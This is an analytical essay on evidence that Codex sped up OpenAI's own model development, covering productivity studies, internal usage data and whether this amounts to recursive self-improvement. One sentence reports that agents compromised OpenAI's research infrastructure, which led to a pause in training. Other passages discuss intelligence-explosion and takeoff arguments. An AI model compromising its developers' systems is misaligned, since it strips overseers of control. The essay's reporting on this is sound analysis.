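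The old day's work, four documents and four pull requests, now takes six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33 per cent. The new day's work, four documents and eight pull requests, takes eight hours but would have taken twelve without AI, a gain of 50 per cent. The increase in the value of the engineer's work should be between these two figures. The range widens quickly as AI improves. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the gain is 67 per cent on the old tasks and 200 per cent on the new ones.

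METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it easy. Some of the applications that Codex built for OpenAI's researchers may be Cadillac tasks. If an application would have taken three working days to build by hand and took an hour with Codex, Codex sped up that task 24-fold. But if the researcher would otherwise have made do with a spreadsheet, Codex didn't save the project three days.

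### Why a faster task may barely shorten the project

If a model speeds up only part of a project, the rest limits the gain:

project time = (1 − share) + share ÷ speed-up of that share

If the model tripled the speed of work that fills 30 per cent of the schedule, the project would take 0.7 + 0.3 ÷ 3 = 0.8 of the original time, making it 1.25 times as fast. Even if that work took no time, the project would still take 70 per cent of the original time, making it 1.43 times as fast. The table gives the speed-up of the whole project for other cases.

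| Share of the schedule | Work three times as fast | Work ten times as fast | Work takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.25 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.67 | 2.17 | 2.50 |

OpenAI did not say how much of its schedule was work that Codex could speed up. Some parts of model development take just as long when engineers debug faster. Teams have to wait for chips that other projects are using. A quick repair saves the hours that a fault would have wasted in a training run, but the run still has to carry out its planned calculations. Alpha testers need to use a model for a while before their session logs are worth analysing, and outside testers such as Apollo Research need time with a nearly finished version.

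An early version could also speed up only the work that remained once it existed. Suppose the first usable version of GPT-5.3-Codex appeared 60 per cent of the way through the project and made the remaining work 1.25 times as fast. The whole project would then take 60 + 40 × 0.8 = 92 per cent of the original time, making it only 1.09 times as fast overall.

The formula assumes that tasks follow one another, but some work on a training run happens while the run continues. Saving an hour on a chart during that time may not bring the release any closer. When a fault halts the run, everything else has to wait until staff diagnose it, so saving an hour there may bring the release an hour closer. Debugging could therefore matter more than its share of staff time suggests.

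*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) shows how large this effect can be among other software developers. The study used data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted autocompletion and both kinds of agent, those that work alongside a person and those that work alone, made 180 per cent more commits (saved sets of code changes), but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases.

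Demirer and colleagues put this down to the stages that people still do, such as reviewing code. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weights, the relation is:

output = (0.5 × code⁻³ + 0.5 × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

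If both inputs start at 1, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21 per cent, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26 per cent.

Their data leave out most software that companies write for internal use, which would include OpenAI's training code. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used internal records from 718 companies up to March 2026 to compare firms that adopted AI tools earlier with those that adopted them later or not at all. After a firm adopted agents, its engineers wrote 30 per cent more lines of code and submitted 23 per cent more pull requests. The number of tasks and projects they finished did not rise significantly, and Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase in finished tasks of more than 12 per cent. More of the code needed revision, and reviews took longer, by 49 per cent according to a French news report, *Les agents IA de codage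 produisent plus de code, mais pas davantage*. These are averages for whole firms, including engineers who hardly used the agents, so they may understate the gains for frequent users.

Review may have been less of a bottleneck at OpenAI. By December 2025, Codex was reviewing every internal pull request, according to OpenAI's summary of Huet's talk, though the summary doesn't mention how much reviewing people still did. Checking a proposed repair to a training run also differs from checking a new feature, because the engineer can often see within hours whether the run has recovered.

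### Feeling faster and being faster

The best-known reason to distrust programmers' impressions of their own speed is a METR trial from early 2025, when agents were much weaker. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to work on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. They actually took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. Experts in economics and machine learning had also predicted large time savings.

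The trial was small, and fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor, the main tool, before. They also had an average of five years' experience with their project, so they were unusually productive without AI. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* by Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026) suggests that the gains depend heavily on the setting. They pooled 14 productivity studies published up to 2025 and expressed the gains in standard deviations, a measure of how much results normally vary. The average gain was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the last two did not differ significantly from zero. Each setting had only a few studies, and most of the tools they tested are now obsolete.

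METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results from more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18 per cent less time (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and the new developers took 4 per cent less (interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

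METR considers these figures unreliable, and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Such tasks would have raised the average. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Developers who did something else while an agent worked found it hard to say how long a task had taken. In its progress report, METR nevertheless concluded that recent models probably bring "material acceleration".

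People's own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in several ways how much more valuable respondents' work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

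METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. The survey's sample was not random, and only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied. METR recommends that AI companies run such surveys themselves, but that they ask about value rather than speed, and ask managers or productivity researchers rather than the tools' users. In OpenAI's launch post, by contrast, the Codex team described how much Codex had sped up its own work.

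### Estimates from records of the work

Another approach is to estimate how long people's AI-assisted work would have taken without AI. Amy Deng of METR (2026) did this with 5,305 transcripts from seven colleagues who used Claude Code in January 2026. GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in each transcript. Deng compared this with the time each person had spent, counting every ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message. By this estimate, the seven people did the work about 1.5 to 13 times as fast with Claude Code. The person with the highest figure usually had more than two agents running at once.

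Deng treats these numbers as a rough upper limit. GPT-5's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of people's own, and usually higher. Some of the work was also optional. One colleague reviewed eight of their pull requests and judged that nearly half of the estimated time was for work that would not have happened without AI.

Transcripts also don't cover the rest of the day. In one of Deng's examples, a researcher spends four hours coding with Claude Code, four times as fast as by hand, and four hours in meetings. That work would have taken 20 hours without the tool, so the researcher is 2.5 times as fast overall. If coding had filled half of the researcher's day before the tool arrived, the formula for partial automation would give only 1.6. The results differ because Deng's calculation is based on the work the researcher does now, while the formula is based on the work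 the researcher did before. The higher figure is right only if all the extra code was worth writing by hand.

Epoch AI applied a similar method to the public code repository for Codex, so it measured the work of some of the people who build Codex. It had three language models estimate how long an engineer without AI would have needed for each merged pull request. It then added up the estimated hours for each of 41 core contributors on each day they worked.

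| Quarter | Days of work by contributors | At least 12 hours' worth | At least 24 hours' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The share of days with at least 24 hours' worth of work rose fivefold between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. That fits the company's claim, but the Codex desktop app came out in the same quarter and GPT-5.2-Codex had been available only since mid-December, so any of them could have contributed. Most days still fell below 12 hours' worth. The estimates are also uncertain, because for a typical pull request the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats them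 as an upper limit on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built something different. The repository mainly shows work on the product, so we can't tell from it whether OpenAI debugged its training run any faster.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft engineers who started using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in the first months of 2026. The researchers used the output of engineers who didn't use the agents to predict how many pull requests the users would have merged without them. The users merged 24 per cent more than predicted (interval 14.5 to 33.7 per cent), and the gain did not clearly fade over four months. To check the method, the researchers reran it as if the agents had arrived in October 2025, and it correctly found no significant effect.

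Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that the same engineers merged 50 per cent more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on at least five days than in weeks when they didn't use one. This may partly be because engineers who have a lot of code to write in a given week both use the agent more and merge more code. The engineers also chose whether to adopt the agents, and a merged pull request may be trivial or need fixing later. Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that Microsoft sells AI tools and owns GitHub. Even so, their method is much better than anything OpenAI disclosed, and their figure is lower than the 70 per cent that OpenAI reported for its own engineers.

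### Can the seven weeks between releases serve as evidence?

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex 49 days after GPT-5.2-Codex. We can't tell from that gap whether the team built the new model in seven weeks or whether Codex sped up the work, because the two projects may have overlapped. A company that starts a six-month project every seven weeks will eventually release a model every seven weeks, even if no project gets any shorter.

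OpenAI did not say when work on GPT-5.3-Codex began. It wrote that the recent improvements in Codex came from research "spanning months or years", so much of the work must have started before GPT-5.2-Codex came out. The release date also depends on factors such as when the safety tests finish and how much improvement the company considers enough for a new version, so a small update can follow quickly even if nobody worked faster.

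GPT-5.2-Codex is also not a clear example of a model built without such help, since Codex was already contributing to its own training experiments in late 2025. To estimate what GPT-5.3-Codex added, we would need to know how long both projects took, how much computing each used and how much time each lost to faults. Codex could also have produced a real gain that the time between releases doesn't show, by speeding up research that will only benefit a later model.

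### The case for believing the staff

OpenAI's staff were better placed than outside researchers to judge how much the model sped up their work. They had done the same kind of work before it arrived, knew which faults would once have taken days to find, and saw which of its suggestions worked. Their growing use of Codex also suggests that it helped, since busy engineers tend to abandon tools that waste their time. VentureBeat reported a tenfold rise in their use between August and October 2025 alone.

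Heavy use of Codex is weaker evidence of a speedup at OpenAI than it would be elsewhere, because OpenAI sells the tool. The Next Web, reporting on OpenAI's later usage figures, noted that the company did not say whether it encourages employees to use Codex. Engineers may also like an agent because it spares them tedious work, even when it doesn't save time.

The developers in METR's first trial also knew their work well, and were still wrong about whether AI had made them faster. But their tasks took two hours on average, so a change of 20 per cent meant about 24 minutes, which is easy to misjudge. A drop from a day to an hour is much harder to misjudge. If Codex did several jobs that much faster for OpenAI, the staff would have good reason to be impressed. They would still have had to guess how much later the model would have come out without it.

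## Did the jobs of OpenAI's staff change within two months?

In the launch post, OpenAI wrote that "many researchers and engineers" there described their job as "fundamentally different from what it was just two months ago". OpenAI mentioned no survey and gave no count. It credited the change to Codex but didn't name a model.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote on X the same week that engineers had told him they could use Codex before December for unit tests, short programs that each check one small piece of code. They said it now wrote essentially all their code and did much of their operations and debugging. Brockman acknowledged that not everyone had made this change.

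"Fundamentally different" is a fair description of how work changed for the engineers he described. Someone who uses an agent only for unit tests still writes the program themselves. If the agent writes the program too, the engineer spends the day explaining what to build, reading the result and deciding whether to accept it. But people whose work changed a lot are more likely to tell the company's president about it than people whose work stayed much the same.

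Brockman's account of how engineers worked before December is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier claims. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI was already crediting Codex with a 70 per cent rise in pull requests in October, and engineers are unlikely to have gained that much from using it for unit tests alone. Either the engineers Brockman described had been slower than their colleagues to hand over work, or the October figure overstated Codex's usefulness.

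### Dating the change

The two months before the launch post began on 5 December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*) and GPT-5.2-Codex a week later. *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (OpenAI, 2025) lists better performance on long tasks and on large code changes, such as moving a project from one system to another. An engineer would need to hand that sort of work to Codex before saying that it wrote nearly everything.

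GPT-5.3-Codex came out on the day OpenAI made the claim, so it can't have caused the whole change. Staff may have used early versions of it for part of the two months, but OpenAI did not say when those became available. The Codex desktop app may also have contributed.

Brockman later credited the December models. In an April interview with Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he said that new releases had raised the share of "your tasks" done by AI from about 20 per cent to about 80 per cent, largely because of better base models (the models that pretraining produces). For years he had tested models by asking for a website that had taken him months to build when he was learning to code. During 2025 this took about four hours and several prompts, but in December a model did it well from one prompt.

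The same month, Brockman used the same percentages for code in a talk at an event for founders and researchers (Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026*, 2026). In the transcript, *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026), he says he thinks coding agents went from writing 20 per cent of "your code" to 80 per cent over the course of December. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026) treated this as a figure for OpenAI. It said 80 per cent could mean the share of lines that AI wrote or the share of coding work in which AI played some part, and that the second reading better fits Brockman's remark about how hard it is to know what AI did not write.

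The passage in the transcript is even less precise. Brockman was advising startup founders, and he gave no source for either percentage. The share of tasks an agent completes can also differ from the share of code it writes. If a project has eight tasks of 50 lines each and two of 1,000 lines each, an agent that does only the eight shorter tasks completes 80 per cent of the tasks but writes 17 per cent of the code.

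People at other companies also date the change to December. *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Spotify's co-chief executive, Gustav Söderström, said the company's best developers had not written a line of code since December. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, said in early February that he had not written any for more than two months. Both were describing work with Claude Code, so GPT-5.3-Codex can't explain their experience. Söderström was speaking on an earnings call and Cherny was describing his own product, but their accounts make it more believable that OpenAI's staff noticed a real change at about the same time.

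Not everyone's job at OpenAI changed in those two months. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team that, as a deliberate experiment, spent five months building an internal product without writing any code by hand. The post appeared on 11 February, so the team must have started in about September. Brockman told the Sequoia audience about a systems engineer who had got no value from any model up to and including GPT-5.3. One evening the engineer gave a later model the design for a complicated optimisation that he had planned to hand to his team the following week. The model wrote the code overnight, found that it was slow, measured where the time was going and improved it repeatedly, finishing the job by morning.

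### What OpenAI asked of its teams

In his February post, Brockman also set a target that by 31 March, people would begin technical tasks by giving them to an agent. OpenAI would hardly have needed that target if most of its technical staff already worked this way.

Brockman asked teams to write shared instructions and skills for their agents. An agent usually starts a job knowing nothing of the previous one. If a project's tests fail unless a certain database is running, every new agent has to discover this until someone adds it to the shared instructions. A skill records a whole procedure. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, OpenAI's study of how people use Codex (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), describes a skill as a folder with a file of instructions and, optionally, scripts and reference material. One engineer can work out how to produce a weekly report and save the method as a skill for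 everyone else's agents to follow.

Teams also had to give agents access to their internal tools. An engineer can look up a figure on a dashboard, but an agent in a terminal needs a command that returns it. Without one, the agent has to wait for a person to copy the data across.

Finally, a person had to be accountable for all merged code, including code the agent wrote. This rule gives engineers a job that the agent can't take over, but it works only if the accountable person understands the code.

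Brockman's target shows that OpenAI was pushing its staff to use agents, and Johnston and colleagues mention a company-wide effort that included training sessions. A job that changes at management's request has still changed, but OpenAI's high usage figures are weaker evidence that employees find agents better, because employees were told to try an agent first.

### What the usage data show

OpenAI published the study in June 2026 with a summary, *How agents are transforming work* (2026). The study counts only output tokens, which are the ones a model generates, not the ones it reads in prompts. For each employee, the researchers calculated the share of output tokens that came from Codex rather than ChatGPT over 28 days, then averaged the shares across employees.

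| Date | Codex's share of output tokens at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Up to August 2025 | Below 10% for the average employee |
| December 2025 | Above 50% for the average engineer |
| January 2026 | Close to zero in legal and recruiting |
| March 2026 | Above 90% for the average engineer |
| April 2026 | Above 50% in legal, finance and recruiting |
| June 2026 | 99% for the average engineer, above 85% for the average employee |

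The timing for engineers fits the launch post well. Codex became their main AI tool in December and was nearly their only one by March. But OpenAI calls the engineers' move gradual. The fastest change in the study came after the launch, in functions such as legal and recruiting, where Codex's share rose from roughly 20 to 75 per cent within a month that spring.

The data support the claim less well for researchers. At the start of 2026, nearly halfway through the two months, the median researcher was using coding agents "only in modest amounts", according to OpenAI's September report on research acceleration. The typical researcher's job had probably not been transformed by then, though the claim about "many researchers" could still be true of an enthusiastic minority, or of people who changed their habits in January.

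The shares are also a weaker measure of a person's job than they seem, because they only compare use of Codex with use of ChatGPT and leave out everything people do by hand. An engineer who writes nearly all their own code, never opens ChatGPT and gives Codex one small task a month would have a Codex share of 100 per cent.

Codex accounted for 99.8 per cent of all output tokens at OpenAI in June. The average of employees' individual shares was well below that, because heavy users count for more in a total. For example, if an engineer generates 990,000 tokens with Codex and 10,000 with ChatGPT, and a recruiter generates 10,000 with ChatGPT alone, Codex's share of the total is 98 per cent, but the average of their two shares is 49.5 per cent.

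OpenAI also reported that between November 2025 and June 2026, the median person's combined use of the two products grew 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in legal. Each measurement of use covers the preceding 28 days, so the 1 November starting point reflects use in October, well before GPT-5.2.

Those seven months extend far beyond the two months in the staff claim. If use had grown at a steady rate, it would have risen about 2.5-fold in engineering and threefold in research between 5 December and 5 February. Engineering use would have reached about four times its November level by the launch, then risen more than sixfold afterwards. Growth was probably not steady, but most of the 27-fold and 56-fold increases may well have come after staff had called their jobs fundamentally different.

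The study's figures on running several agents at once are better evidence of what people's jobs had become. In the week before 11 June, 28.6 per cent of OpenAI's Codex users had at least five agents working at the same time, and only 10.7 per cent never had more than one, compared with 67.4 per cent of users at other organisations. The median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours on 11 June. Employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work on an average day, the equivalent of three agents working around the clock.

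Keeping track of five agents is a different job from writing code. However, the concurrency figures cover only one week, four months after the launch. They are good evidence that many jobs at OpenAI had changed by June, but they don't show how many had changed by February.

The Next Web objected that every statistic in the study comes from a company with a financial interest in the product. That is a reason to want outside access to the data, but logs recorded at the time are still better evidence than staff's later impressions. Johnston and colleagues also warn that OpenAI isn't typical, since its employees know the models well and can use them without limits.

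### Why tokens measure use and not output

Suppose an engineer asks ChatGPT for a function and pastes the 300-token answer into a project. A month later, she asks Codex for a similar function. Codex searches the project, writes the function and some tests, runs them and corrects a mistake, generating 6,000 tokens in total. She has used 20 times as many tokens to add one function, as before. The second function may be better, and she no longer has to paste it in, but the token count measures neither improvement. If Codex goes wrong twice and she has to restart it each time, the count rises to 18,000 tokens, 60 times the original, for the same result.

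Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that part of the growth reflects this move from chatbots to agents. A later part of the growth came from people using agents more intensively.

A better model can also reduce token use. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex achieved its coding benchmark results with fewer tokens than any earlier model. If engineers had given it the same work as before, their token use would have fallen while their output stayed the same.

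People may also use tokens for reasons that have little to do with the work. The Star's *More! More! More! Tech workers max out their AI use* (2026), a reprinted New York Times column, reported in March that employees at OpenAI and Meta competed on internal leaderboards of token use. OpenAI's heaviest user, an engineer, had processed 210 billion tokens in one week. The founder of an AI startup estimated that one agent running continuously uses 700 million tokens a week, so the engineer's total would equal that of about 300 such agents. An OpenAI employee told the columnist that this level of use did not seem sustainable.

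Fortune (2026) reported that some employees at Meta and Amazon had agents do useless tasks to climb similar rankings, which the companies soon dropped. OpenAI's use of medians keeps a few extreme users from distorting its growth figures, but it would not correct for a whole department running more agents to keep up with colleagues.

### What the change cost

More code also means more work for the people who keep OpenAI's systems running. In July 2026, Laura Entis of Every reported that one team's volume of pull requests had grown five- to tenfold in a year, which the team's head, Emma Tang, called a "deluge". The team maintains the infrastructure for moving and analysing data from products such as ChatGPT and Codex.

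Much of the new code came from people in non-technical jobs. Some were creating programs for Flink, a system that analyses continuous streams of data, without knowing how it works. A typical problem is an app that refreshes every few seconds although its data changes once a day. Reliability problems such as late data and dashboards that would not load became more common. When something broke, the author often couldn't help because they did not fully understand the code they had submitted. Tang said this left only her team responsible for it.

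Brockman's rule about accountability should have prevented this, but an author can be named as responsible for a change and still be unable to fix it. Human reviewers did still look at every pull request to OpenAI's internal data analysis agent, which more than 5,000 staff members used.

Even if the quality of code stays the same, more code means more faults. If 2 per cent of changes cause a fault, a team that receives 100 changes a week has two faults to deal with. At 1,000 changes a week it has 20, and the fault rate would have to fall to 0.2 per cent to get back to two.

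Venkat Venkataramani, who runs applied infrastructure at OpenAI, told Entis that expanding the automated tests would only let more code through. He wants perhaps ten successive filters, starting with instructions that guide Codex as it writes. If each filter caught half of the remaining faults, ten would let through about one fault in a thousand. That assumes the filters miss different faults, but review agents may well miss the same ones as the agent that wrote the code if they run on the same model.

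Eight months before the article, in about November 2025, colleagues who wanted a change to the data analysis agent asked its maintainers for it on Slack. By about January, they were asking whether they could write the change themselves. By May, they were bringing changes that Codex had written and asking for a review. The first shift falls within the two months in OpenAI's claim, but the second came well after that period.

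Engineers now spend part of their time writing instructions for Codex. When Molly O'Connor joined the data platform team in October 2024, she would respond to an alert, debug the problem and move on. Now she may also update Codex's shared instructions so that it can handle similar problems. James Katz's team wrote a skill that lets approved colleagues request data exports without writing a database query. Within a couple of weeks, the skill accounted for more than half of the export system's use, and Katz had to handle unusual cases and write up undocumented parts of the system. This took time from the team's other infrastructure work.

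The skill also saved work. One night a data export failed, and an agent on a researcher's laptop reported it on Slack. Katz was on call but asleep. The agent diagnosed the failure and tried several approaches, and by morning the researcher had the data.

Tang compared her engineers to bricklayers who have become construction managers, each checking whether about ten Codex threads are doing the right thing. Much of O'Connor's daily work is different, but she is still responsible for keeping the data infrastructure reliable and secure. Venkataramani expects code review to change next, with engineers checking the prompt or plan behind a change instead of reading its code, though they would be accountable for that code.

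## Does this count as recursive self-improvement?

The development of GPT-5.3-Codex counts as recursive self-improvement (RSI) only if the term covers almost any help that AI gives to AI development. Many people, including OpenAI, now use it that broadly. In the older, stricter sense, an AI designs a better AI, which then designs a better one still, and nothing OpenAI disclosed about the model comes close to that.

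### Good's argument and Yudkowsky's version

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the idea of recursive self-improvement in his 1965 article "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

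Good's argument starts from a machine that is already better than people at everything. GPT-5.3-Codex failed on about 94 per cent of attempts to explain hard faults in OpenAI's research, so his conclusion doesn't apply to it. Good also left open how much better each new machine would be. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on never total more than 20. If each redesign instead adds one and a half times as much as the one before, the first ten add more than 1,100 points. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this return on reinvested thinking the key issue in Good's thesis.

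Yudkowsky imagined an AI that rewrites the code it thinks with. This makes it better at many things, including programming, so it finds further ways to improve the code. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, he argued in December 2008 that such a process would almost certainly either stall or take off ("FOOM") rather than progress steadily at a human pace.

A language model can't easily improve itself in that way, because nobody can edit its weights the way programmers edit ordinary code. Codex can rewrite a harness or a grader, but producing a more capable model normally requires more training. Each round of improvement therefore takes chips and time, however quickly the AI works.

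### A gain that comes once and a gain that compounds

Four days after that post, in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky explained why a single improvement is not enough. A man who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays him $500 a year. He has used his earnings to raise his earning power, but if he spends the interest, he will simply earn $100,500 every year. If he starts with $100,000 in bonds at 5 per cent and reinvests 80 per cent of the interest, his holdings grow by 4 per cent a year:

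value after t years = $100,000 × 1.04^t

They are worth about $219,000 after 20 years and $711,000 after 50. Yudkowsky compared the single bond to a compiler (a program that turns source code into machine instructions) that optimises itself. The compiler becomes faster once, and optimising itself again brings no further gain.

Yudkowsky also suggested telling a strong loop from a weak one by changing the tool and seeing how much the rate of progress changes. Some people thought that chip-making was already recursive because chip engineers use computers. Yudkowsky guessed that if Intel's engineers had to work with ten-year-old computers, computing power would double every 19 months, perhaps, instead of the usual 18. A reader objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on such old machines, and Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many of them together.

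For contrast, he imagined engineers who run as software on the chips they design. The first doubling takes 18 months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so the next takes nine months, and the one after that four and a half:

18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

On paper, computing power becomes infinite within three years. Yudkowsky said this would not happen, because chips have physical limits. He used the example to show how much engineers who run on computers differ from engineers who use them. OpenAI's staff use Codex, so they are much more like Intel's real engineers.

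In posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), the economist Robin Hanson was sceptical that tools which improve tools lead to a takeoff. He pointed out that people have always used tools to improve other tools, often in loops. By his count, only three such bursts of improvement had substantially changed the growth of the world economy. He gave Douglas Engelbart as an example of a failed attempt. Engelbart's team invented the computer mouse and built an early hypertext system, and he wanted them to use their tools to make better ones. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and Hanson saw no sign that the tools had made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools.

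Engelbart's team is a closer precedent for Codex than Good's machine, because its members also used the product they were building. Hanson thought most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community before they work well. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools didn't speed up engineering enough to produce the next round of improvements. But a mouse only helps a person work, whereas Codex can do some of the work itself, so the benefit of improving it could be much greater.

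### Two definitions from June 2026

*When AI builds itself*, which the Anthropic Institute published in June 2026, defines RSI as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Unlike Good's machine, this system doesn't need to surpass people at everything, but it would have to decide what the next model should be like, write the code and run the training. Anthropic wrote that "we are not there yet" and that RSI was not inevitable.

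OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a policy proposal dated 2 June 2026, reports "early signs" of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in current systems. It defines RSI as AI development that is accelerated by AI. GPT-5.3-Codex easily meets that definition if we accept the staff's view that it sped up their work. The 2025 Codex models that wrote much of their own research harness would also meet it, and an autocompletion tool that saves an AI engineer ten minutes a day might too. The definition doesn't require the loop to repeat, or the resulting model to be any better at speeding up research.

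A broad definition suits the document's purpose. OpenAI was asking the US government to measure progress towards RSI before it became an emergency, and said policymakers had no reliable way to do so. If the term covered only the full form, there would be no "early signs" to report. But a reader who knows the term from Good or Yudkowsky could easily think the statement meant that a runaway process had begun. By September, OpenAI was describing "aligned, full RSI" as something it did not yet know how to reach safely, which suggests that it also needed a separate name for the stricter idea.

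### Five tests for GPT-5.3-Codex

Many cases lie between an AI that saves an engineer some time and one that builds its successor alone. Five questions help place GPT-5.3-Codex among them.

*Did AI contribute to a later AI?* Yes, OpenAI said it did, and interviews with its staff about using the Codex app for training support the claim. Help from either an early version or GPT-5.2-Codex would count, because both came before the finished model. This is the easiest test to pass, since even a compiler used to build training software would pass a version of it.

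OpenAI did not disclose enough to tell whether Codex's contribution made the model more capable, and not only cheaper or more convenient. The work on caching and GPU clusters did not make it more capable. Debugging the training run could have, but OpenAI did not name a specific improvement or link any of the model's benchmark gains to Codex. The largest gain in the launch post was on OSWorld-Verified, a test of using a visual desktop, where the score rose from 38.2 per cent for GPT-5.2-Codex to 64.7 per cent. It is not known how much of that rise, if any, came from Codex's fixes.

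Whether this counts as recursive self-improvement also depends on what we compare the model with. If Codex finds a faulty grader that would have lowered the new model's benchmark score by four points, the model scores four points higher than it would have without Codex, but no higher than its designers intended. For the gains to compound, the AI also has to improve the design.

The available evidence suggests that AI did not choose what to improve. In one example from the launch post, a researcher wanted to know how much more work the model was doing per turn, and the model worked out how to count it. Anthropic describes three levels of responsibility that its staff take on as they gain experience. A newcomer might repair a broken export button, a more experienced engineer might find out why a network slows down under load, and a senior engineer might decide what the team should build next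 quarter. The tasks OpenAI credited to Codex fit the first two levels.

People at OpenAI were still making the larger choices seven months later. In its September report, OpenAI said that people set its research priorities and that high-level planning remained a "minimal fraction" of what its agents wrote. That fraction is weak evidence by itself, because a one-line decision can set the direction for thousands of lines of code. A better example comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He believed that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research if it concentrated on that, but it had decided that RSI and automated alignment research were more urgent. (Alignment research is work on getting AI to act as people intend.)

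People still drove the self-improvement loop, although some steps ran unattended, such as applying the text-matching rules to every session log. In OpenAI's account, Codex proposed fixes, built applications for human researchers and analysed data with a data scientist. OpenAI did not describe a closed loop, in which a system would find a weakness, devise a change, train a model with it, judge the result and start again.

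By mid-August, according to OpenAI, agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day that a person worked. This ratio measures how long agents ran and is weak evidence of who was in charge. A researcher who gives three agents detailed instructions every morning would produce about the same figure as one who lets them choose their own projects. People could also stop the work, as OpenAI did in July when it suspended reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

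OpenAI published nothing in February that could show whether the better model then made larger improvements. The launch post covers a single release, which is one turn of the loop, and a comparison needs at least two. Yudkowsky's method would be to have one team build the next model with GPT-5.3-Codex and an equally good team build it with GPT-5.2-Codex. The loop would be weak if the second team finished a day later and strong if it finished three months later. OpenAI reported no such experiment, though the models it has released since then provide some indirect evidence.

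Recursive self-improvement requires the new model to be better at improving AI, not just better in general. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than its predecessor on the two tests OpenAI used to measure that ability. It did improve at command-line work, but that is weak evidence that each round will bring larger gains than the last.

### AlphaEvolve, a narrower and better-documented case

In May 2025, nine months before GPT-5.3-Codex launched, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better versions of a program. A person supplies the program, marks the parts the system may change and writes a function that scores the result. Google's Gemini models then propose changes, and the system runs and scores each new version. It stores the promising ones and includes some in later prompts so that Gemini can build on them. This cycle can repeat many times without human input.

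One of the programs was a kernel that Google used to train Gemini. Chips multiply large matrices by cutting them into smaller tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule for choosing tile sizes. Google's engineers collected matrix shapes from real use, used half of them in the search, and kept the other half to check that the rule worked on other shapes.

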